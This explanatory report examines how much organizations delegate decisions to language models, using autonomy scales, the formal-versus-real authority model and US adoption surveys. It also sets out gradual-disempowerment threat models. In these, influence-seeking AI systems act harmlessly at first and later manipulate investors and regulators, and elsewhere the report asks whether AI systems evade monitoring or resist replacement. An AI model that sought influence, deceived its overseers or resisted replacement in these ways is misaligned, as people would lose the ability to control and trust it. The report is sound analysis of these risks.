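# How far organizations have handed work and decisions to language models, 2024 to 2026

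## What counts as an AI system making an organization's decision

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text, code or instructions to other software. Companies, public agencies and their leaders now use these models to draft documents, analyze information, write programs and, in some cases, make decisions that employees used to make. The extent of that last use matters beyond management because, in some accounts of how AI could go wrong, people lose control over society gradually, without a sudden catastrophe, as AI systems take over the work and judgment that economies and institutions depend on. Whether the world is moving that way depends on how many consequential decisions the models handle. A decision is consequential if it materially affects people, money, rights or safety, or if it is hard to reverse.

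Much of the current discussion concerns agents, which are language models given tools so that they can take actions such as running code, changing records or sending messages. However, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition even among the leading developers. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on the model directing its own process and use of tools. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, reserve the term for systems that plan over many steps and act across other systems. They exclude a single call to a language model inside a fixed sequence of software, which some practitioners also call an agent. So when a company announces that it "runs agents", readers learn little about which work or decisions it has handed over.

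An AI system can also have tools without being free to use them unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to act, from autonomy, the extent to which developers design a system to run without its user's involvement. A program that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has little agency and a lot of autonomy. One that can use many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

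### A loan application, stage by stage

Suppose a bakery asks a bank for $200,000 to buy ovens. Someone first has to decide which criteria apply and which answers are possible (yes, no, a smaller sum, or the full sum against collateral). The bank then gathers facts from tax returns, bank statements and credit records. Someone turns the facts into a recommendation, and someone with the authority to decide approves or refuses the loan. The bank carries out the decision by sending a contract and releasing the money. Months later, it may review the decision by auditing a sample of files or tracking which borrowers have stopped paying.

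AI can handle any of these stages without handling the others, and banks already divide the stages between AI and staff in different ways. TD Bank Group, a Canadian bank, has an agent for mortgages and home-equity credit that classifies documents, extracts key information and writes a summary memo for the underwriter, the employee who judges the application, according to CDO Magazine's *TD Bank Group Launches First Agentic AI Model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* reports that the stage before an underwriter could open the file used to average about 15 hours and now takes under three minutes. The agent saved this time in gathering facts, before the underwriter judges the application. An applicant would still see a faster decision, which is how the headline of Crosman (2026), *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, describes it.

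First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for a different part of the work, the compliance review of applicants for government-backed small-business loans. The agents cut the review time from 8–10 hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Other lenders use AI closer to the lending decision itself, to score borrowers and draft loan memos, often before updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). TD's car-finance arm has an automated platform that uses machine learning for credit adjudication, the decision to approve or decline credit, according to TD's *Our Strategy*. Such machine learning long predates language models, so a count of "AI decisions" that includes it is a poor measure of language models' role.

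### Five steps of authority

These arrangements differ in what has to happen between the AI's output and its effect on the world. Five steps cover the range.

| Step | In the loan case | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI informs | The model summarizes the bakery's accounts | Weigh the facts, choose and act |
| 2. AI recommends | The model proposes approval at a stated interest rate | Choose and act, with a proposal in front of them |
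| 3. AI acts after approval | An agent prepares the contract and the payment and releases them when an officer confirms | Confirm or stop each case |
| 4. AI acts within limits and people check samples | The agent grants loans under $50,000; staff read one file in twenty | Set the limits and inspect some cases afterwards |
| 5. AI acts without routine review | The agent grants loans and nobody looks unless something goes wrong | Respond to complaints and failures |

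A level of autonomy applies to a stage of work or a type of action, so one system can have several levels at once. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, an actor may have permission to propose something but not to execute it. Arora and colleagues describe a hospital agent, specified on paper but not deployed, that coordinates patients' discharge. The agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order, whatever instructions it receives.

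The scale also helps to separate adoption from depth of integration. Adoption is any use of AI by a firm or worker in a stated period. Depth of integration is how much of an organization's work and decision-making depends on AI. A firm where one analyst opens a chatbot once a fortnight and a firm whose software grants loans are both adopters. About 75% of surveyed UK financial firms used AI, according to 2024 findings repeated in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 55% of AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making. The first percentage counts firms, while the other two count uses. All three cover AI of every kind and date from a time when agents were much weaker, so they don't indicate the level in late 2026.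 They still show how a reader who saw only the 75% could overestimate how much the industry relied on AI to make decisions.

Another weakness of counting uses is that a spam filter gets the same weight as a system that prices mortgages. The scale therefore has to be used alongside three further dimensions.

Delegated tasks differ in how much is at stake and whether the action can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists both among eleven task characteristics, calling them criticality and reversibility. Its examples of irreversible actions are executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email, while drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible. Some decisions are only partly reversible. If a bank mistakenly refuses a bakery a loan, it can withdraw the refusal the following week, but the bakery may have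 lost its lease by then. The paper also lists verifiability, which is how hard it is to check a result. Loan decisions are harder to check than code, because tests can expose faulty code in minutes but a bad loan may take years to become apparent.

The remaining dimension is dependence, or whether the organization could still do the work without AI. The eleven characteristics leave it out, understandably, since it describes an organization's staff and records more than a task. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader asks who will be the experienced decision-maker in five years if junior employees no longer do the work that teaches judgment. Bader gives no data on how often this happens. Dependence still needs its own entry because it doesn't follow from how much the AI is allowed to do. A bank could use AI only to inform decisions, the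 lowest step, and be unable to lend if the system went down because nobody left on the staff can read a set of accounts. Another bank might let an agent sort its mail without review and still be able to have staff take the job back the next day.

### How the scale compares with published ones

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation back decades, from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation issued by the engineering body SAE. For AI agents, it adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, which has five levels named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator asks the AI for help, which corresponds roughly to informing and recommending. An approver signs off on consequential actions and clears obstacles while the agent does everything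 else, so this level combines action after approval with action within limits. An observer can read the logs and pull an emergency switch, which is close to action without routine review. No level corresponds to checking samples afterwards, a common way for organizations to supervise people.

The Feng scale is an awkward measure of human control. Its "user" can be another AI system, so a low level of autonomy does not guarantee that a person is involved. The scale also classifies systems by their design, and an organization may use a system in ways its developers did not intend.

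Role names also differ in meaning between frameworks. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, includes an "AI autonomy spectrum" with labels similar to those of Feng and colleagues. According to a summary by the law firm TLT, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, AI at the consultant point compares options and makes recommendations. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human, who advises an agent that is already planning and doing the work. Two banks that both report "consultant level" could therefore be describing quite different uses of AI.

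### Formal and real authority

An officer who confirms two hundred payments without reading them is on the same step as one who studies every file, because in both cases AI acts after approval. The officers differ in what the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call real authority, which is effective control over a decision, as opposed to formal authority, which is the right to make it. They were writing about ordinary firms, where shareholders have limited control over the board and top executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) later applied both terms to human control over AI.

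Their model has a principal, who is the boss, and an agent, who is the subordinate (the economists' word has nothing to do with software). The two face a set of projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. By putting in effort, the principal learns all the payoffs with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who knows the payoffs picks her own favorite, whatever the agent has proposed. If only the agent knows them, she accepts his proposal, and she has good reason to. At least one project on the list would be a disaster, so picking blind is dangerous, whereas the agent's favorite gives her, on average, a fraction α of the best available profit B. When she holds formal authority, her expected payoff is therefore

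EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

The factor (1 − E)e in the middle term is the probability that the principal is uninformed and the agent is informed. In those cases the agent's choice prevails even though the principal has the right to decide, so this probability measures the agent's real authority.

Suppose the principal is a loan officer and the agent is a language model. The officer forms an independent view in 10% of cases, so E = 0.1. The model always has a recommendation, so e = 1. The AI therefore holds real authority in (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 90% of the decisions, while the officer keeps formal authority in all of them. If the model gave no recommendation on a fifth of the files, e would be 0.8 and its share would fall to 72%. The officer would still have real authority in 10%, and in the other 18% nobody would have a basis for deciding.

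Applying the model to AI is an illustration, and the 10% is invented. The calculation assumes that an uninformed reviewer follows the recommendation, a behavior Aghion and Tirole derive from a particular set of payoffs. In a footnote, they describe a variant in which one of the serious projects would lose the principal money, and she can withhold her signature until the agent produces evidence that rules that project out. Similarly, a loan officer who refuses every memo that lacks proof of income keeps some control without forming her own view. The analogy is also limited because an informed agent in the theory knows the payoffs, whereas a language model can produce a recommendation for every file and be wrong about many of them. Following its recommendations may therefore cost the bank more than the theory implies.

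How low E falls depends partly on circumstances. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates, or little time before a decision is due, investigates less and endorses more. One employee approving the output of several fast agents is in both positions. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model so that a human chooses how much effort to spend alongside an AI. They find that a better AI gives the human less reason to look, and that people may "fall asleep at the wheel". Under the simple cost function they use for illustration, if the AI finds the answer in 90% of cases and the human likes its choices as much as her own, she would learn the answer for herself only 10% of the time, even with the final say. This result describes incentives, and experiments are needed to find out what reviewers actually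 do.

The timing of a boss's review also affects how much authority she hands over. Aghion and Tirole compare approval in advance with an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead and the boss can stop the project later, at some loss. She then intervenes only when she would lose more by leaving the project alone than by stopping it. A bank that moved from approving each loan to checking a sample afterward would hand over some real authority even if the checkers were as well informed as before, and it would hand over more if the loans were harder to unwind.

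The formula leaves out the framing stage because an informed principal in the model sees every project. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval. Bader's article makes the same point about a credit officer who studies a risk score after the system has ranked the options and filtered the evidence. If the AI never lists "a smaller loan secured on the ovens", the officer may read the bakery's file carefully and still choose from an incomplete list.

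This is difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. For AI, the raw count can also mislead because people who review very different shares of cases may overrule the model equally often. Suppose the officer forms her own view in 10% of cases, agrees with the model in 80% of those, and approves the rest without forming a view. She overrules the model in 2% of all cases. A colleague who studies every file and agrees 98% of the time also overrules it in 2%, but she has real authority over everything she signs. To tell the two officers apart, an investigator has to know what each could see and do. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request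 further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior.

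## How much decision authority the gradual-failure stories need

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, as well as Jan Kulveit and co-authors, have written well-known gradual-failure stories, in which people lose control over society step by step. None of the stories gives the percentage of decisions AI would have to make for people to lose control. Comparing them with evidence about banks, software firms or ministries therefore requires estimating how much authority AI holds in each story, both when people start to lose control and when they have lost it.

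### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure over short periods and goals that are not. A campaign can find out by trial and error which message makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so organizations get better at what they can measure, such as reducing reported crime, faster than at what they wanted, such as preventing crime.

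In one gradual-failure story, police forces eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors still own the companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect on the world. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these investors have formal authority and almost no real authority.

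This story can start with very little AI. Organizations already pursue poor measures, and Christiano compares the early stages to corporate lobbying. For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and improve it. Eventually this becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate it too, and the automated system pursues a measurable goal of its own. AI then determines most of what institutions do, although people may still sign the documents.

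Part II adds AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system seeking influence would have a reason to score well because good performance can bring influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it "very plausible" that it would by default. Early on, they would do useful work and appear harmless. A bank's records could therefore look the same whether its agents were reliable or were waiting for a chance to gain influence.

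This story ends when people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In a version without a visible catastrophe, military leaders issue an order and find that no person or system carries it out. Either ending requires AI to control systems that society cannot do without, which might account for only a small share of all consequential decisions.

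Both parts assume that AI spreads widely before the failure. Christiano writes that if progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. So low delegation in the wider economy could be evidence against a gradual failure without being evidence against a sudden one.

### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021) is about disasters that no single AI system or company causes. In the main example, technology companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then discover that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the remaining firms automate theirs too.

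In one gradual-failure story, the most automated firms, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, trade increasingly with each other and form a "production web" that can run without outside input. The web supplies people with plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that anyone has been harmed. The firms still have boards, but the directors can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they rely on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are well defended.

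At the start of this story, AI only makes recommendations, the second-lowest of the five steps in the loan example. Competition then drives firms to give it more authority. Critch tells other versions with the same outcome to show how little the details matter. In one, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports on spending, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example, since it keeps going if one member wanders off. If he is right about competition, a bank that keeps its human loan officers won't change the outcome, because more automated lenders will take its customers.

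A shorter example in the same essay concerns human approval. Two hostile countries use AI to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people monitor its output and have public instructions to retaliate if they see an attack. A malfunction starts the war in both versions. The people monitoring the system have the formal authority to hold fire, but they act on its faulty report.

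### Six claims about institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the reasons why institutions serve people at all. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and similar systems are "fairly aligned" today, in the sense that they broadly produce what people want.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labor and thought.
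3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn economic power into political influence, for instance, and use the influence to gain more economic power.
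6. If the systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to sustain themselves.

Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. A government that relies on human soldiers has to consider that they may refuse an order. These checks work without a vote or a law, but they disappear if machines replace these workers and soldiers.

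Wages also connect implicit alignment to explicit alignment. Most households use wages to pay for their purchases, which influence what firms produce. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, human consumers would account for a shrinking share of demand, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) disputes this step. He points out that people would still own capital, and that if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own anything, since an owner can stay competitive by letting them make money for her without oversight. On this view, a small number of people end up with economic power, but humans still hold it. The objection is a good one, but it assumes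 that the systems serve their owners, and the investors in Christiano's story own capital and are still deceived. Davidson accepts this, and concludes that the convincing versions of the story involve either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among humans. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, defended the stronger thesis that people would lose control even if every AI system did as instructed.

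Competition drives delegation here, as it does in Critch's story. A company or state that waits for slower human decisions loses business or military strength to one that doesn't, even if all would prefer to wait. Sahoo (2026) adds in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that people who stop making decisions lose the expertise to challenge them, which makes further delegation harder to resist.

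The gradual-failure stories can end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their share of wealth and influence falls toward zero. In the absolute case, they can't reliably get what they need to live, for example because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. Rising incomes would be evidence against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment.

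For Kulveit's story to begin, institutions must depend on people and have incentives to reduce that dependence. The story may not require AI to work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win business while their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still hold every job.

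*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a forum essay, doubts the stories' starting assumption that institutions are fairly aligned now. It cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 US policy issues, in which majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. Kulveit and co-authors don't claim that current systems are just, only that they have some alignment to lose. So a finding that an agency ignores the public supports their story only if the agency ignored the public less before it used AI.

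### What each story requires

| Requirement | Christiano, Part I | Christiano, Part II | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that no longer needs people | Start: little. End: human reasoning can't compete, though people may still have jobs | Start: little. End: people can't run essential systems unaided | Start: some management or engineering. End: nearly all work in the web's firms | Start: enough to make institutions less dependent on people. End: most labor and thought |
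| Consequential decisions AI makes | Start: few. End: most, in effect | Start: few. End: those that control essential systems | Start: AI recommends. End: nearly all in the web's firms | Start: few. End: most, in effect |
| Inability to reverse | Only at the end | Only at the end | Only at the end | Only at the end |
| Spread across economy, state and culture | Wide by the end | Enough essential systems to fail together, or the armed forces and police | The economy; governments only have to fall behind | All three, each weakening the others |
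| AI systems that seek influence | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Evidence that people still produce most culture would count against Kulveit's story but hardly affect Critch's main one. Evidence that AI systems never seek influence would rule out Part II but not the other three stories in the table. A law requiring a human signature on every important decision wouldn't prevent any of the four, because people can keep formal authority to the end in all of them.

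Every gradual-failure story needs the loss of control to be irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, argues that dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough for permanent disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules. On the interview podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explains how people might lose those ways. He imagines that people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then they have no other way to get the work done, and the system they have built is powerful enough to stop them from undoing the change.

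### Observable tests

These requirements become useful once it is clear what evidence would meet them. Six questions can be put to organizations and economies.

- Could an organization keep working if its AI systems failed for a month? The work requirement is close to being met where the remaining staff couldn't take over, or where firms operate with almost no employees. Heavy use of AI doesn't meet it if each important process still stops without people. Employment and labor-income data can address the same question for whole countries.
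- In how many consequential decisions did a person form an independent view of the case? AI's share includes the decisions it makes without routine review and those whose reviewers lack the time or evidence to disagree.
- What happens when an organization takes a function back? Irreversibility would show up as failed attempts, in which the organization can't find qualified staff or loses so many customers that it restores the AI. If organizations regularly bring people back within months and stay in business, the requirement is unmet.
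- Do organizations that delegate more decisions outgrow similar ones that delegate fewer? Critch and Kulveit both rely on this pressure. If firms with human decision-makers hold their market share, the main engine of both stories is weak.
- How far has the delegation of important decisions spread? For Kulveit's story, it would have to reach companies, public agencies and the media, and a loss of control in one would have to make control harder in another. Heavy delegation in software and customer service alone would fall well short.
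- Do deployed AI systems try, without instructions, to widen their access, avoid monitoring or prevent their replacement? Repeated cases would support Part II. A clean record would be weaker evidence against it, because the story predicts good behavior early on.

All of these also require knowing whose authority remains, which a national average would not show. Suppose a handful of executives direct thousands of obedient agents while everyone else loses influence. Humans would still literally be in control, but the result would be the concentration of power that Davidson thinks is more likely.

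### What a low level of delegation can show

All the stories begin with people making most decisions, so finding that they still do in 2026 doesn't refute any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has real authority over 2% of a country's consequential decisions. That share would reach 64% in five years if it doubled every year, but would take 31 years if it grew by two percentage points a year. One survey can't distinguish these cases, and even two or three annual surveys might not if the errors are as large as the changes.

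However, a story that fits every possible level of delegation would be worthless as a prediction, so its defenders should accept some findings as evidence against it. The strongest evidence would be that the share of consequential decisions delegated to models stayed flat for years while models became much more capable and cheaper to use. Growth in delegation that was limited to actions that are easy to undo would also count against the stories. And if voters, courts and owners gained stronger means of control as AI took over labor, explicit alignment would be making up for the loss of implicit alignment, contrary to Kulveit's third claim.

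Rising delegation alone wouldn't confirm the gradual-failure stories either. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* likewise doesn't treat deferring to an AI assistant as inherently a problem. A bank whose agent grants small loans has delegated many decisions, but it keeps most of its control if it can inspect and rewrite the agent's criteria.

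### Resistance and uneven spread

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He examines Kulveit's argument and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which less severe AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. People have fought back against new technology, however. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811–1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.

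Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to produce a global loss of control. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Communist Party in China can control deployment directly. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI changes politics enough to redirect AI development. A steady rise in delegation could then stop before the feared technology arrives.

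This is a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates from adoption figures, but it may not refute the gradual-failure stories, because resistance would also have to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might also defend them. He finds it "fully imaginable" that events follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

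The charge of ignoring opposition also fits Christiano and Critch poorly, and Jedlička doesn't analyze either of their stories in detail. Christiano expects populist demands for reform and expects some states to slow down, but thinks those states will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch's story, governments demand reports and citizens ask for a shutdown. The disagreement is therefore about whether a country can restrict delegation without suffering losses that make it give up. Comparing jurisdictions with different rules should help settle this. If strict jurisdictions keep people in charge of lending, hiring or policing for years without losing much ground to looser ones, that would support Jedlička's expectation of diverging paths.

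### Slow organizational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a similar outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

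Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and how well it performs on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Many consequential decisions, including loans, are open-ended in this sense. Organizations would then have good reason to keep people in charge of such decisions long after handing over coding or customer messages. That would give society time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it starts to unfold, and that they can use AI to help fix it.

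Slowness alone doesn't rule the stories out, though. Christiano thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast, but he still worries about a transition that takes several years. He also doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, so waiting for one is risky. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks may not protect open-ended decisions either, because an organization can replace a goal it can't verify with one it can. For example, a bank that can't verify whether its loans help local businesses survive can score them on first-year repayments and let an agent maximize those, which is the step that Part I warns about.

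Sahoo also expects institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck to eliminate it and to consider this rational. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every bottleneck. They ask how drug testing could become faster, and they favor reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand AI's failures. Once human review is the slowest part of a process, organizations could give reviewers better tools and more time, or they could stop reviewing. The two views differ on which organizations will do, and adoption rates don't show which they chose.

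## What surveys of firms, workers and managers report

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, cites estimates from three reputable surveys that in late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used it for their jobs, and 78% of employees worked at firms that used it. An earlier Federal Reserve review of 16 surveys also found a wide range, with estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 running from about 5% to 40%. Because the estimates vary so much, people can cite a reputable survey to argue either that AI use is widespread or that it has barely begun.

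### One firm, one worker or one payroll

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and gets roughly 20,000 responses. Each firm counts equally, whatever its size. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which 5,000–6,000 people typically answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The 78% comes from 1,032 executives' answers to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which weights firms by number of employees.

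Suppose 30 of an accounting firm's 1,000 employees use a chatbot. The firm adds one adopter to the Census count and 30 to a count of workers. In the executives' survey, all 1,000 employees count as working at a firm that uses AI.

The executives also chose from a longer list of technologies. Its seven categories included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a firm that used robots but not chatbots would count as an AI user. Firms that used language models to generate text accounted for only 54% of employment. That figure is more comparable to the 41% of workers, and the gap of 13 percentage points is unsurprising because a firm can adopt a tool that many of its staff never use.

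About 35% of the workforce had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. A Gallup survey in mid-2025 found that 8% of workers used AI daily.

### How much the weighting explains

Allen's note gives the share of firms and of employment in each size class. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated AI use by firm size from Census data, averaging the six surveys up to early October 2026. The table below combines the two. The rate for firms with 1–49 employees is a simple average of the four smaller classes that Willison lists. The last column is hypothetical and assumes that every firm with at least 250 employees uses AI.

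| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | AI use, October 2026 | AI use, invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 100% |
| **Average weighted by firm** | | | **23.1%** | **23.6%** |
| **Average weighted by employment** | | | **34.3%** | **67.6%** |

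To get the firm-weighted average, multiply each adoption rate by the share of firms and add the results:

0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 = 23.1

Weighting by employment instead gives 34.3. In the hypothetical case, the firm-weighted average rises by only half a point, while the employment-weighted average almost doubles. Every large employer in the country could therefore adopt AI with hardly any effect on the Census Bureau's headline rate.

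But even the invented case doesn't reach 78%, so weighting can't be the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census and the executives' survey. Allen thought that firm size and sampling probably explained "a considerable share" of the gap, which now looks slightly too high an estimate. Before weighting by employment, 69.4% of the executives' firms used AI, whereas only about 30% would in a sample with the same mix of firm sizes and the Census rates from October 2026.

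Several differences could explain the remaining 46 points. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks and gives a few examples of AI, while the executives saw a list that may have reminded them of systems they wouldn't otherwise have called AI. Census respondents may also think the Bureau means substantial use, because it originally worded the question to capture that. Executives may feel pressure to report using AI as a sign of efficiency. However, Allen notes that respondents may have been inclined to underreport it soon after generative AI became popular, when firms worried about its security.

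Executives may know more about their firms' AI use than the people who fill in the Census form. About 10–11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Leaving them out would raise the 18% only to about 20%, so these answers explain little of the difference between the surveys. But some respondents may have answered "no" without knowing.

Allen recommends using the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the population survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. The executives' survey gives a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. On this reading, the 78% doesn't show how much those firms depend on AI.

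### A new question in November 2025

Before November 17, 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording was meant to capture more than simple tasks like drafting emails. On that date, the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot could have answered "no" in September and "yes" in December without changing how it used AI.

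Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the rate had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and that the new wording took it to about 18%. The change of wording therefore raised the rate by more than the previous two years of growth had. The effect differed by industry. Measured adoption more than doubled in manufacturing, rising by 7.5 points. It rose by 10.6 points in professional services, such as law and consulting, but this was an increase of only 47% because the starting level was much higher. The reason may be that analysis is the service a consultancy sells, so much of its AI use would already have counted under the old question.

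The Bureau couldn't run the old and new questions side by side. A government shutdown stopped data collection from October 1 to November 13, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), and the Bureau introduced the new question when the survey resumed. A chart that joins the old and new figures would show a sudden jump in AI use, mostly because the wording changed.

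### The latest readings

Adoption has grown quickly under the new question as well. The national rate rose from 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording to 24.6% in the one covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census figures. Firms took up AI faster than they had expected, since their answers in the spring implied a rate of about 22% by the autumn. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October.

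The wording changed again on October 19, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. It also added new examples, including forecasting, pricing and customer-service agents. The next two national readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents. The rate for health care and social assistance fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but readings for a single sector vary a lot from one survey to the next.

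About a quarter of American firms now use AI by this measure, but the rate varies widely by sector. In the survey ending May 3, 2026, it was about 40% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 14% in retail. A gradual-failure scenario in which AI comes to run most of the economy would require use to be spread much more evenly across sectors, though the sectors that use AI most could matter out of proportion to their number of firms.

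Other counts for 2026 are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, but the data come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the exact figure as 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's transaction sample. Ramp observes payments, so its data don't rely on anyone's memory or guesses. But firms that use Ramp may be unusually keen on new software, and payment data don't show what a firm did with the product.

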